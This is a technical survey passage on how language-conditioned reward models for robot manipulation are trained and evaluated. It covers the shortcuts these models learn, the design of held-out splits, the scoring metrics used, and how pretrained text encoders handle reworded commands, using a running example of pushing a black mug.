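# How language-conditioned reward models generalize to reworded commands, new objects and new scenes

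## What a language-conditioned reward model is and how it is trained

A language-conditioned reward model is a learned function that takes a record of an agent's behaviour and an instruction in ordinary words, and returns a number for how well the behaviour fulfils the instruction. The agent is typically a robot arm or a simulated character, and the record is typically one or more camera images. Researchers use the number to train the agent or to choose among its possible actions. A person can then set a new task by typing a sentence, provided the scores stay accurate for sentences, objects and scenes absent from the training data. Researchers have studied this kind of generalization since at least 2018.

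The older alternative is to program the reward by hand. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) illustrate why this is laborious with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The code would have to accept an L in any position and orientation and ignore blocks of other colours, and each new kind of instruction would need more such code.

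The running example here is a simpler task, pushing a black mug to the right. It is one of the test tasks in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), which uses a simulated robot arm at a table with a drawer, a faucet, a black mug and a white mug. The paper's reward model, LOReL, takes an image from the start of the attempt, the current image and the instruction, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For "push the black mug right", the number should be near 1 once the mug has moved at least 2 cm to the right, which was the paper's criterion for success, and near 0 if the arm has moved but the mug hasn't. With the same images and the instruction "push the white mug down", the number should be near 0 in both cases.

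The model is a function $R(o_{1:t}, \ell)$, where $o_{1:t}$ are the observations up to time $t$ and $\ell$ is the instruction. Some models use the whole video so far, while others use only two frames, as LOReL does, or one.

### How an agent uses the score

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, each step earns a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

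$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) gives later rewards less weight. The reward model supplies $r_t$, so for the mug, $r_t = R(o_{1:t}, \text{"push the black mug right"})$. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

A learned reward can be combined with human feedback. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy on recorded demonstrations that their reward model had scored. They then let the robot practise a new instruction, and added a bonus to the learned reward whenever a human supervisor confirmed success.

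Planning uses the same score without training a policy. It requires a dynamics model, which predicts the images that would follow a given sequence of actions. In simulation, Nair and colleagues sampled 200 sequences of 20 arm movements, predicted the images each would produce, and scored the last image against the instruction. They kept the highest-scoring tenth, sampled new sequences similar to those, and after three rounds had the robot carry out the best one.

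### Classifiers, regressors and similarity scores

The number can mean several things. In a classifier it is the probability that the behaviour has completed the task:

$$R(s_0, s_t, \ell) = P(\text{success} \mid s_0, s_t, \ell),$$

with $s_0$ the initial image and $s_t$ the current one. A threshold turns this into a success detector, which answers yes or no. Bahdanau and colleagues paid their agent a reward of 1 at every step where the probability exceeded 0.5, and nothing otherwise.

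Newer classifiers often start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images or video together with text. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, put the matter to such a model as a question, "Did the robot successfully…?", and trained it further on human judgements. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the further training. They give a VLM the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and take as the reward the log-probability that the model's next word is "True":

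$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid o_{1:t}, \ell).$$

A yes-or-no reward has an obvious drawback for learning. An arm that has just reached the mug earns the same zero as an arm that has wandered off to the drawer. A progress regressor instead predicts how far the task has got. ReWiND's training target for frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames is simply $t/T$, so the thirtieth frame of a sixty-frame push has the target 0.5. For a video $o'$ of some unrelated behaviour, the target is zero throughout. The basic loss adds up the squared errors:

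$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t},\ell) - t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o'_{1:t},\ell)^2.$$

Progress can also be a single grade for a whole episode. Lee and colleagues use five levels, partly because people can assign them more consistently than fractions. On three simulated manipulation tasks, they found that policies learned faster from learned progress scores, whether graded or continuous, than from a learned yes-or-no score. The target $t/T$ is used for convenience, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that real progress is uneven. For example, careful alignment may take a long time and change little before one movement finishes a whole stage.

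The remaining form compares vectors. CLIP, a widely used pair of networks, converts a text and an image into vectors of the same length. Its training data are images with captions. For a batch of $N$ such pairs, with $c_{ij}$ the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) sets it out, is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)},$$

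where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the image lies closer to its own caption than to the others, and a mirror-image term does the same for captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a reward, with no training on the task:

$$R(o_t,\ell) = \frac{f(\ell)\cdot g(o_t)}{\lVert f(\ell)\rVert\,\lVert g(o_t)\rVert},$$

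where $f$ converts text and $g$ converts images. Their prompts described postures, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They also tried a second prompt for the neutral state ("a humanoid robot") and reduced the weight of whatever in the image vector had no bearing on the difference between the two prompts.

This basic version of the similarity form suits instructions that describe a posture much better than those that describe a change, such as "push the black mug right". A posture is visible in one image, but a single image of a mug on the right side of the table doesn't show whether the mug moved there or began there. Researchers still use the CLIP score, usually to supplement another reward, although *MARVL* (2026) shows that images from five manipulation tasks match their own instructions only weakly.

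### Training pairs and the loss

A classifier needs examples of fulfilled and unfulfilled instructions. The positive examples are behaviours labelled with what they accomplished, and the behaviours need not be skilful or even intended. Nair and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of random arm movement in simulation, and a script compared the positions of the objects before and after. If the black mug had ended up further left, the script labelled the episode "move the black mug left". For a real robot, they paid crowd workers to watch 3,000 recorded episodes and write a command that matched what the robot had done.

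Negatives are harder to come by, because robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations. The simplest remedy is a swap: take a behaviour from one episode and pair it with the instruction from another. A video of the drawer closing, together with "push the black mug right", becomes an example of failure at no cost. (Researchers have since designed more demanding negatives, such as instructions that the behaviour only partly fulfils.) With the positives in a set $\mathcal{D}$ and the negatives in a set $\mathcal{N}$, training minimizes the binary cross-entropy:

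$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_0,s_T,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log R_\theta(s_0,s_T,\ell)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s'_0,s'_T,\ell')\sim\mathcal{N}}\big[\log\big(1-R_\theta(s'_0,s'_T,\ell')\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $s_T$ for the final image. If the model returns 0.9 for a true push of the black mug, that example adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it returns 0.9 for the closing drawer under the same instruction, the example adds 2.3. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to remove them. The swapped negatives make the score depend on the instruction. When Nair and colleagues left them out, average success on the six simulated tasks fell from 56% to 27%.

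The swap treats any two different strings as different tasks, which is a significant flaw for reworded commands. The crowd workers' most frequent commands include "open the left drawer" (140 times) and "open left drawer" (101 times) as separate entries. A video labelled with one can be used as a failure of the other under the rule for choosing negatives. Nair and colleagues knew that some negatives would be false in this way and found that the model still learned a useful reward. But each such pair trains the model to reject a paraphrase, meaning a reworded instruction that the same behaviour fulfils.

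Bahdanau and colleagues had a related problem. They drew their negative examples from states the agent had recently reached, and as the agent improved, more and more of these examples were actually successes. They therefore discarded the states that the reward model scored highest, and got the best results when they kept only the lowest-scoring quarter.

Human labels avoid both problems but take a lot of work to collect. Du and colleagues had raters watch attempts at a known instruction and mark whether and when each one succeeded, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The negative examples are therefore real failures at the instructed task. The training set for one simulated household contained 546,887 trajectories.

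### A fixed set of instructions, and the shortcuts it permits

The loss is an average over the instructions in the training data, which come from a fixed source called the model's instruction distribution. Often this source is a template grammar, a set of sentence patterns with slots. The grammar of Bahdanau and colleagues generates 990 instructions about blocks on a grid. People can also write the instructions. Crowd workers in the LOReL project wrote 6,000 annotations, containing 1,699 distinct commands. The public robot data in ReWiND's training set are a larger collection, with about 59,000 distinct task strings. In every case, the loss constrains the score only on instructions like those in the source, paired with behaviours like those in the recordings.

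It also leaves open how the model arrives at a low loss. Suppose a training set held only LOReL's six test tasks: opening and closing the drawer, turning the faucet left and right, pushing the black mug right, and pushing the white mug down. Pairing each behaviour with each of the five wrong instructions gives 30 negatives, and in 26 of them the instruction names an object other than the one that moved. A model that checks only whether the named object moved, ignoring the verb and the direction, gets those 26 and all six positives right. Its four errors are on the drawer and the faucet, where the data contain both directions. It makes no errors on the black mug, which only moves right in this data, but it would also give full reward to a robot that pushed the mug left. LOReL's actual simulated data were richer, since random movements push mugs in every direction and the labels name the direction.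 The same reasoning applies to any dataset in which the object alone usually gives the answer.

Which shortcut a model learns depends on what its training data fail to penalize. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that the reward model Robometer responds to the category of the task but not to which of two drawers the instruction names. Progress regressors can learn a different shortcut. Their target, $t/T$, is a function of time, so a network that can detect a frame's position in the video can predict the target while ignoring the mug. Zhang and colleagues therefore attached a position marker only to the first frame. This shows the network where the video starts, so it can tell a push from a pull, but doesn't give it frame numbers from which to compute progress.

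### The argument for learning rewards

A reward specifies what the agent should achieve and leaves it to find out how. The case for learning a reward model, rather than training a policy directly on the same instructions and demonstrations, goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

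In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) apply this argument to language with the command "go to the fruit bowl". A detector of fruit bowls in the agent's camera view is a valid reward for this command, and the same detector can be used in every house. A policy has to produce a different route in each house, so it fails if it doesn't generalize in both language and navigation. With a reward, the agent can learn the route by practicing after it arrives in a new house. Where time or safety rules out practice, Fu and colleagues allow that a policy may be the better choice.

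*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection for language models, which is that a reward model can only lose information relative to the data it was trained on. The paper proves that, under idealized assumptions, if the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of functions, training through a reward reaches the same optimum as training the policy directly. Yet in practice, training through a reward often works better. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so the reward is easier to learn from the same data. Their experiments used text summaries, so applying this explanation to robots is an extrapolation, but it seems plausible for the mug because checking that it has moved correctly is easier than moving it.

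A learned reward can also encode more of its training environment than intended. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studies rewards inferred from demonstrations. Adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward, where $s$ and $s'$ are successive states and $\Phi$ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged, so one cannot tell from demonstrations whether the inferred reward contains such a term. If the reward depends on actions, the term can encode where each action led during training, and the reward may then favour the wrong actions on a table with different friction. The paper proves that a reward depending only on the state avoids this problem if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment's dynamics meet a certain condition. Models such as LOReL, which score images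 but not actions, are at least close to that safer form.

That protection covers changes in how the world responds to actions, but not necessarily changes in how it looks or how people talk about it. The fruit-bowl detector still has to recognize a new bowl in a new kitchen, with no examples of either. Learning a reward therefore shifts much of the difficulty from control to recognition. Du and colleagues write that reward models trained on human preferences are often accurate only for the tasks and narrow conditions in their training data.

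## What held-out tests vary and what their scores measure

A held-out split is test data that researchers keep out of training and that differs from the training data in a stated way. A result on such a split is evidence about that difference and little else. For example, a reward model that scores new videos correctly under the command "push the black mug right" may still fail under "push the dark cup right", or with a mug on another table. Published tests change the words, the objects, the scene, the robot or the policy, often several at once. Between them, they use half a dozen different scores to summarize the results.

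### What a test can change

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) systematically lists such changes, though for policies rather than reward models. It describes a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 or 0 for what the robot did. A change to the task is visual if the initial images change, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be any combination of the three, which gives seven categories. The paper divides these into 22 axes, such as viewpoint, action verbs and the shape of an object.

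Not all of this carries over to reward models. If the black mug is filled with sand, a policy has to push harder, and Gao and colleagues count hidden mass as a behavioural change. But the correct score for a given video of the mug stays the same. A reward model also has to score whatever a policy does, including behaviour that isn't in its training data. A taxonomy of tasks doesn't cover new behaviour, because the task itself hasn't changed.

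For reward models, the definitions can start from the correct score. Let $R^*(o,\ell)$ be the score that behaviour $o$ deserves under instruction $\ell$. A reworded instruction $\ell'$ is a paraphrase of $\ell$ if

$$R^*(o,\ell') = R^*(o,\ell) \quad \text{for every behaviour } o,$$

and a learned model $R$ has paraphrase invariance if it satisfies the same equation. For a near-miss instruction, the equation fails for at least some behaviours.

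The table applies this to the mug. The assumed training recordings show one robot at one table from one camera, with a black mug and a white mug. The commands include "push the black mug right" and "push the white mug down" but never "push the white mug right".

| Change | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The sentence is new, but it is a paraphrase of a training instruction | "Shove the black mug to the right" |
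| Synonym for a known object | A rewording whose only new part is the name or description of an object from training | "Push the dark cup right" |
| Recombination | The task is new, but its words, object and action all occur in training separately | "Push the white mug right" |
| New object | The task involves a kind of object that no training recording contains | "Push the teapot right" |
| New action | The task requires a change that no training instruction describes in any wording | "Turn the black mug upside down" |
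| New scene | The task stays the same, but the room, table or background differs | The black mug stands on a kitchen counter |
| New camera or distractor | The scene stays the same, but the viewpoint moves or an irrelevant object appears | The camera hangs overhead, or a stapler lies beside the mug |
| New robot | The task stays the same, but the arm or gripper is absent from training | A robot hand with five fingers pushes the mug |
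| New behaviour | The task and robot stay the same, but a policy absent from the training data produces the attempts | The arm nudges the mug with its elbow |

When a test introduces a rewording, a synonym, a new scene, a new camera, a distractor or a new robot, the model has already learned the correct answer, and its score should not change. A recombination, a new object or a new action is harder in principle because the training data contain no correct score for that task.

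Fu and colleagues built two test sets with commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". The first is a recombination split, which keeps the training houses but pairs familiar objects and places in ways that didn't appear in training. The second puts familiar objects in new houses. Of the 1,413 tasks, 236 are in the first test set and 173 in the second.

### Hard cases

Nair and colleagues replace "black mug" with "dark cup" in their tests and list the change under unseen nouns. The reward training included the object but not this noun for it. A model can therefore pass by matching "dark cup" to "black mug" in the text alone, without recognizing an unfamiliar object in an image. Readers who take "unseen noun" to mean "unseen object" will credit the model with an ability that the test didn't measure.

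The same list gives "shut cabinet" as a rewording of "close drawer". This is harmless in the simulation, where the table has a drawer and no cabinet. But the desk in the real-robot experiments had two drawers and a cabinet, so the two instructions would describe different tasks there. Whether one instruction paraphrases another therefore depends on the scene. "Dark cup" would also fail as a paraphrase on a table with a navy-blue cup.

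Another difficult instruction is "pick up the marker". Nair and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the set of all instructions that describe task $i$, and point out that one instruction can belong to several of these sets. On a desk with a blue and a green marker, "pick up the marker" describes picking up either. In these terms, two instructions are paraphrases only if they describe exactly the same tasks:

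$$\{\,i : \ell \in \mathcal{L}_i\,\} = \{\,i : \ell' \in \mathcal{L}_i\,\}.$$

"Push the mug right" and "push the black mug right" are not paraphrases, because pushing the white mug right fulfils only the first command. Yet the two commands agree on every video in which only the black mug moves, so a test built from such videos would not reveal the difference. Nair and colleagues set their own model the looser goal of recovering the reward of some task that the instruction describes. A model that accepted only pushes of the black mug for "push the mug right" would meet that goal, but it would wrongly reject half of the acceptable outcomes.

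A definition of robustness to rewording that works for policies can also be too weak for reward models. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy paraphrastically robust if it produces the same optimal behaviour when the wording changes but the intention doesn't. One long push is an optimal response to both "push the black mug right" and "push the black mug at least ten centimetres right", so a policy could safely treat the two commands alike. A reward model has to distinguish them, because a push of five centimetres fulfils only the first.

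Some instructions make distinctions that don't appear in the model's input. LOReL takes two images, so it can't capture tasks such as "close the drawer slowly", as Nair and colleagues acknowledge. For "push the black mug right slowly", a fast push and a slow push may produce the same two images. A low score for sensitivity to "slowly" would then reflect the choice of input, and more training on the same two frames wouldn't help.

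Changing the camera viewpoint can change the correct score for a directional command, such as one to push the mug to the right. When the table is filmed from the opposite side, a push to the robot's right appears as a movement to the left in the image. If "right" means the robot's right, the correct score stays the same, and the model has to work out where the robot is. If it means the right of the image, the same push should now get a low score. A camera test with directional commands has to specify in advance which meaning applies.

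When a reward model builds on a pretrained model, "unseen" can usually mean only "absent from the reward training". The pretraining data for LOReL's text encoder included the word "cup", and a large vision-language model's pretraining data presumably included teapots. Even within the reward training, an "unseen" object may be new only to the instructions. Du and colleagues count "push the train engine with water bird" as an unseen task because no training instruction mentions either object, but both could still have appeared in the training videos.

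An "unseen task" of this kind tends to change several things at once. The words are new, the objects and the required motion may be new, and in this test set new agents carry out the task. Any of these could explain a model's failure. Gao and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to what they call atomic perturbations, roughly those with a single change. Changing "pick up plate" to "push the cup" doesn't qualify, because both the verb and the noun differ. *LIBERO-Para* (2026), a paraphrase test for robot policies, similarly varies the wording of the action and the wording of the object separately.

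### What common splits fail to isolate

The easiest split is a random one, which holds out, say, a tenth of the recorded episodes. Every instruction, object and camera in the test set then probably appears in training too. This split can show whether the model has merely memorized particular recordings, but it doesn't test how the model handles any of the changes in the table.

Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule for RoboReward. They split the episodes by the task descriptions that came with the source datasets, so that no description appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A model therefore can't score well by recalling the score of the exact command. But two descriptions can be worded differently and still mean the same task. The LOReL crowd workers wrote both "touch the tabletop" and "touch surface of table", and a split by description could put one in training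 and the other in the test. Some of the "unseen tasks" would then be rewordings of training tasks. Counting them would require grouping the descriptions by meaning.

Lee and colleagues also have a language model correct the spelling and grammar of the instructions, as in "palce dishes in the dish rack". In principle, this could slightly increase the overlap between training and test instructions, because two original descriptions that differ only by a typo can fall on opposite sides of the split and become identical after correction. The split rule also applies only to the original descriptions, so a counterfactual instruction written for a training video, as an example of failure, could match the real instruction of a test video.

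Many of the source datasets consist largely of demonstrations from a single scene and setup, so Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 episodes from each. They split the data within each source, so the same laboratory's table, arm and camera can appear in both training and test data. A model could therefore score well on this split even if it had only learned what success looks like on those particular tables.

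In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier projects for testing large reward models mainly on validation or test versions of their training datasets, where the robot arms, camera angles or scenes were already familiar. They kept one test set of that kind, RBM-EVAL-ID, and recorded another, RBM-EVAL-OOD, at three institutions so that no model in the comparison had trained on it.

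New recordings remove the overlap, but they also change the scene, the camera, the task and sometimes the robot at once. Changing them together seems right for estimating how a model will do in a new laboratory, where all of these differ. It is less helpful for finding the cause of a failure, which requires changing one thing at a time.

Szot and colleagues partly separate the effect of rewording from the effect of new houses. All their test sets use new houses, so a low success rate on reworded instructions could be due to the houses. But one test set keeps the training instructions and changes only the houses. The difference between the success rate on that set and the success rate on reworded instructions is a reasonable estimate of how much rewording lowers performance.

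The effect of changing a command is easier to isolate in a reward model than in a policy. A policy has to act again when it receives a new command, and the second attempt may go differently by chance. A reward model can score the same video under both commands, so any difference in its scores comes from the words or from randomness in the model's output, if it has any. Filming one push with two cameras isolates the effect of viewpoint in the same way. Testing a distractor, such as a stapler, takes more work because someone has to repeat the push with it on the table or edit it into the video.

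### Scores for verdicts and grades

For a success detector, the obvious measure is the share of verdicts that are correct. This misleads when successes and failures are unequal in number. If 90 of 100 videos show the mug moving right, a detector that always answers yes is 90% accurate. Du and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes accepted}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures rejected}}{\text{all failures}}\right).$$

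The detector that always answers yes accepts every success and rejects no failure, so it gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.

A model's accuracy can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per clip or per episode. Du and colleagues cut each episode into short clips and classify each one separately. For their household tasks, an episode passes if any of its clips does. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 5% of the clips from failed attempts, and the errors are independent. A failed attempt with ten clips would then pass with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

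For graded rewards, the usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE). With $r_i$ the correct grade of episode $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the predicted one,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

On Lee and colleagues' five-level scale, 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 2 a small but insufficient change, 3 good progress with major requirements violated, 4 a single minor requirement missed, and 5 complete success. A mean absolute error (MAE) below 1 means the predictions are off by less than one level on average.

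Unlike balanced accuracy, the MAE a model gets by guessing depends on the mixture of grades in the test. On a test with equal numbers of all five grades, a model that ignores the video and always answers 3 has an MAE of 1.2. If the correct grade is 5 for four fifths of the episodes and 1 for the rest, a model that ignores the video and always answers 5 has an MAE of 0.8. MAEs from tests with different mixtures of grades are therefore hard to compare unless the papers also report the MAE of the best constant guess.

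### Scores for order

A per-frame progress reward needs a measure of its own, because correct grades for every frame are expensive. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, proposed the value-order correlation (VOC). In a video of expert behaviour, progress should rise from beginning to end, so the order of the frames can stand in for human labels. If $q_t$ is the rank of frame $t$'s score among the $T$ scores, and no two scores are equal, the rank correlation is

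$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t - t)^2}{T(T^2-1)}.$$

The metric is 1 if the scores rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. Earlier work had judged score curves by eye on a few selected videos, and training a policy for every task and robot would have taken too many resources.

Papers don't all compute VOC the same way. Liang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between the scores and the time steps, which also depends on how evenly the scores rise. The sequence 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 1 has a rank correlation of 1 with time but a Pearson correlation of about 0.72. If the task is completed in one sudden movement, that uneven curve could be a better reward than a steady rise.

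A more serious weakness of VOC is that a function that ignores the images and the instruction and simply returns $t/T$ scores 1 on every video. Ma and colleagues warn that vision-language models often do something close to this when they receive the frames in order, producing values that rise steadily however good or bad the attempt. They therefore shuffle all the frames except the first, which they keep as a reference point. Chen and colleagues keep the frames in order and separately check whether the time index alone could explain their scores.

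Shuffling the frames keeps a reward model from using their order to infer progress, but it doesn't add failed attempts to the test. VOC tests of reward models use only successful videos, because nobody expects progress to rise steadily in a failed attempt. Lee and colleagues raise this point about OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that ranks vision-language models by VOC on successful demonstrations. But a policy in training fails most of the time at first, and the reward has to distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

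Kendall's tau measures this ability. Take $n$ attempts at the same task with a known order of quality, such as failed, partial and successful, and compare every pair. A pair is concordant if the model gives the better attempt the higher score, and discordant if it gives the better attempt the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Liang and colleagues compute this version, $\tau_a$, from the score at the end of each attempt. A pair with tied scores adds to neither $C$ nor $D$ but still counts in the denominator, so a model that gives every attempt the same score has a $\tau_a$ of 0.

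The invented scores below show how far these measures can diverge. Two models score three five-frame attempts at "push the black mug right". The correct final progress for the three attempts is 1, 0.5 and 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success: the mug moves 5 cm | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 |
| Partial: the mug moves 1 cm | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 |
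| Failure: the arm misses the mug | 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 |
| VOC on the success | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau on the final scores | −0.33 | 1.0 |
| MAE of the final scores | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

Model A has the better VOC, and its Pearson correlation on the successful attempt is 0.999. But it gives its highest final score to the attempt that missed the mug. Of the three pairs of attempts, it orders only the partial and successful ones correctly, so its tau is $(1-2)/3$. A policy trained on Model A would have a slight incentive to miss the mug. Model B's score dips once in the middle of the successful push, which lowers its VOC to 0.9, but it gets everything else right.

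### Scores for the response to the instruction

All the figures in that table come from a single instruction, so Model B could get the same scores if it only measured how far any mug had moved in any direction. Tests need to vary the instruction as well, because a model can wrongly give the same score when the task changes, or a different score when only the wording changes.

A video-instruction confusion matrix detects the first error. Take successful videos of $K$ different tasks and score every video under every one of the $K$ instructions. The matching pairs lie on the diagonal and should have high scores, and everything else should be near zero. Liang and colleagues condense the matrix $M$ into the column-normalized diagonal mean, which divides each diagonal entry by the sum of its column and averages the results:

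$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{M_{jj}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} M_{ij}}.$$

A perfect model gets 1. A model that ignores the instruction gets $1/K$, whether the columns stand for videos or for instructions.

How demanding this is depends on the tasks in the matrix. LOReL's six test tasks include two that involve different mugs, so the model that checks only whether the named object moved scores 1 on each of those columns. It scores 0.5 on each of the two drawer columns and two faucet columns, because it also gives full marks to movement in the opposite direction. Its mean is 4/6, or 0.67, against 0.17 for a model that ignores the instruction, which looks respectable even though it can't tell opening from closing. If the six tasks were replaced with four pushes of the black mug, one in each direction, the same model would score 0.25, which is the guessing level.

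The second error shows up as a flip rate. Let $v(o,\ell)$ be 1 if the score reaches the success threshold and 0 otherwise. For $N$ behaviours $o_i$ with original instructions $\ell_i$ and $m$ paraphrases $\ell_{ik}$ of each, a simple version is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[v(o_i,\ell_{ik}) \neq v(o_i,\ell_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour stays fixed, as it does in the benchmark of Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. One could instead count the behaviours for which at least one paraphrase flips the verdict. That share can only grow as the paraphrases become more numerous, so it is comparable only between tests that use equally many.

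A threshold hides some changes and exaggerates others. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip and a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't, though the larger fall would matter more to a policy that learns from the raw score. The average of $|R(o_i,\ell_{ik}) - R(o_i,\ell_i)|$ avoids this problem. But both measures give a paraphrase that only adds "the" the same weight as a complete rewrite. *LIBERO-Para* makes the same objection to plain success rates for policies, and its proposed metric, PRIDE, accounts for how far each paraphrase departs from the original in meaning and syntax.

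A useless detector can still have a low flip rate. A detector that accepts everything never flips, and neither does one that accepts any movement of the black mug, whatever the verb or direction. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models for written answers, defines robustness as similar scores for inputs with the same meaning, and treats sensitivity to changes of meaning as a complementary property. A fair test for the mug would score one video of a push to the right under both "shove the black mug to the right" and "push the black mug left", and count the detector as correct only if it accepts the first and rejects the second.

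## Reworded commands and pretrained sentence encoders

Rewording a command doesn't change the camera images, so any new difficulty lies in the text encoder, the part of the reward model that turns the instruction into a vector. In 2021, Nair and colleagues found that LOReL handled new wordings much better when its text encoder was pretrained on general text. In 2025, ReWiND added instructions written by a language model. Both changes helped, but the tests measured something looser than paraphrase invariance. Sentence vectors are also known to handle opposites such as "open" and "close" poorly.

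### Why unseen words fail without pretraining

Suppose the encoder starts from random numbers and learns only from the reward data. It keeps a table $E$ with one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. For "move dark cup right", it looks up four rows, and its later layers combine them into a single vector $e(\ell)$. The rest of the model, $h$, then scores the images against that vector:

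$$R(o,\ell) = h\big(o, e(\ell)\big).$$

Training changes a row according to how the loss responds to it. If the word $w$ occurs in no training instruction, the model never looks up its row, the loss doesn't depend on it, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_w} = 0$$

at every step. The row for "cup" therefore ends training with essentially the random numbers it began with. LOReL's reward training ran for 390,000 iterations, but no number of iterations would help.

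If a reward model learns its word embeddings from scratch and "cup" never appears in training, nothing moves the embedding of "cup" closer to "mug" than to "faucet". When a command then contains "cup", the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and the loss has not constrained how they process it. The resulting score may be high or low, and it doesn't indicate that the word was new.

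### What a frozen encoder adds

A pretrained encoder has learned from far more text than any robot dataset contains. LOReL uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. Such models learn by filling in missing words. "Cup" and "mug" fit many of the same gaps, so training pushes the model to give them similar vectors. Nair and colleagues kept this encoder frozen, so reward training didn't change it and the similarities remained.

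The rest of the model can then treat a new wording much like a known one nearby. Let $K$ be the steepest rate at which the score changes as the text vector moves. For an instruction $\ell$ and a paraphrase $\ell'$,

$$\big|h(o,e(\ell')) - h(o,e(\ell))\big| \le K\,\lVert e(\ell') - e(\ell)\rVert.$$

If the paraphrase's embedding is close to the original command's and $K$ is small, the score can barely change. But pretraining only helps with the distance between embeddings. $K$ depends on the reward training and could be very large for a model that has memorized its training commands.

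To counter such overfitting, Nair and colleagues added a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each of the 768 numbers in the text vector during training, so the model had to give the same answer for vectors close to each command's. The noise vector typically has a length of $0.1\sqrt{768/3} = 1.6$, but its typical size along any single direction is only about 0.06. A paraphrase shifts the text vector in one direction, so the noise probably protects against slight rewordings better than against drastic ones.

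Training the encoder further on the robot data would adjust the vectors for "mug" and "drawer" but could fail to adjust those for "cup" and "container" to match, which would undo part of the benefit. In early experiments for ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues found that such fine-tuning sometimes hurt generalization, since they had few demonstrations. They acknowledge that with a frozen encoder, the model may fit some robot tasks poorly if the pretraining data contained nothing like them.

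Frozen text encoders are still common. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a frozen T5, another pretrained language model, and uses the text vector to scale and shift each component of the robot's state before scoring that state. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses the newer Qwen3-0.6B, also frozen.

### LOReL's test with reworded commands

The training instructions in LOReL's simulation used a very narrow range of language. A script labelled each random episode with a stock phrase for every object that had moved, such as "turn the faucet right". It shuffled the phrases and joined them with "and", or wrote "Do nothing" if nothing had moved. This produced 2,311 distinct instructions, but nearly all of the variety came from combining the same few phrases, so most synonyms a person might think of were absent.

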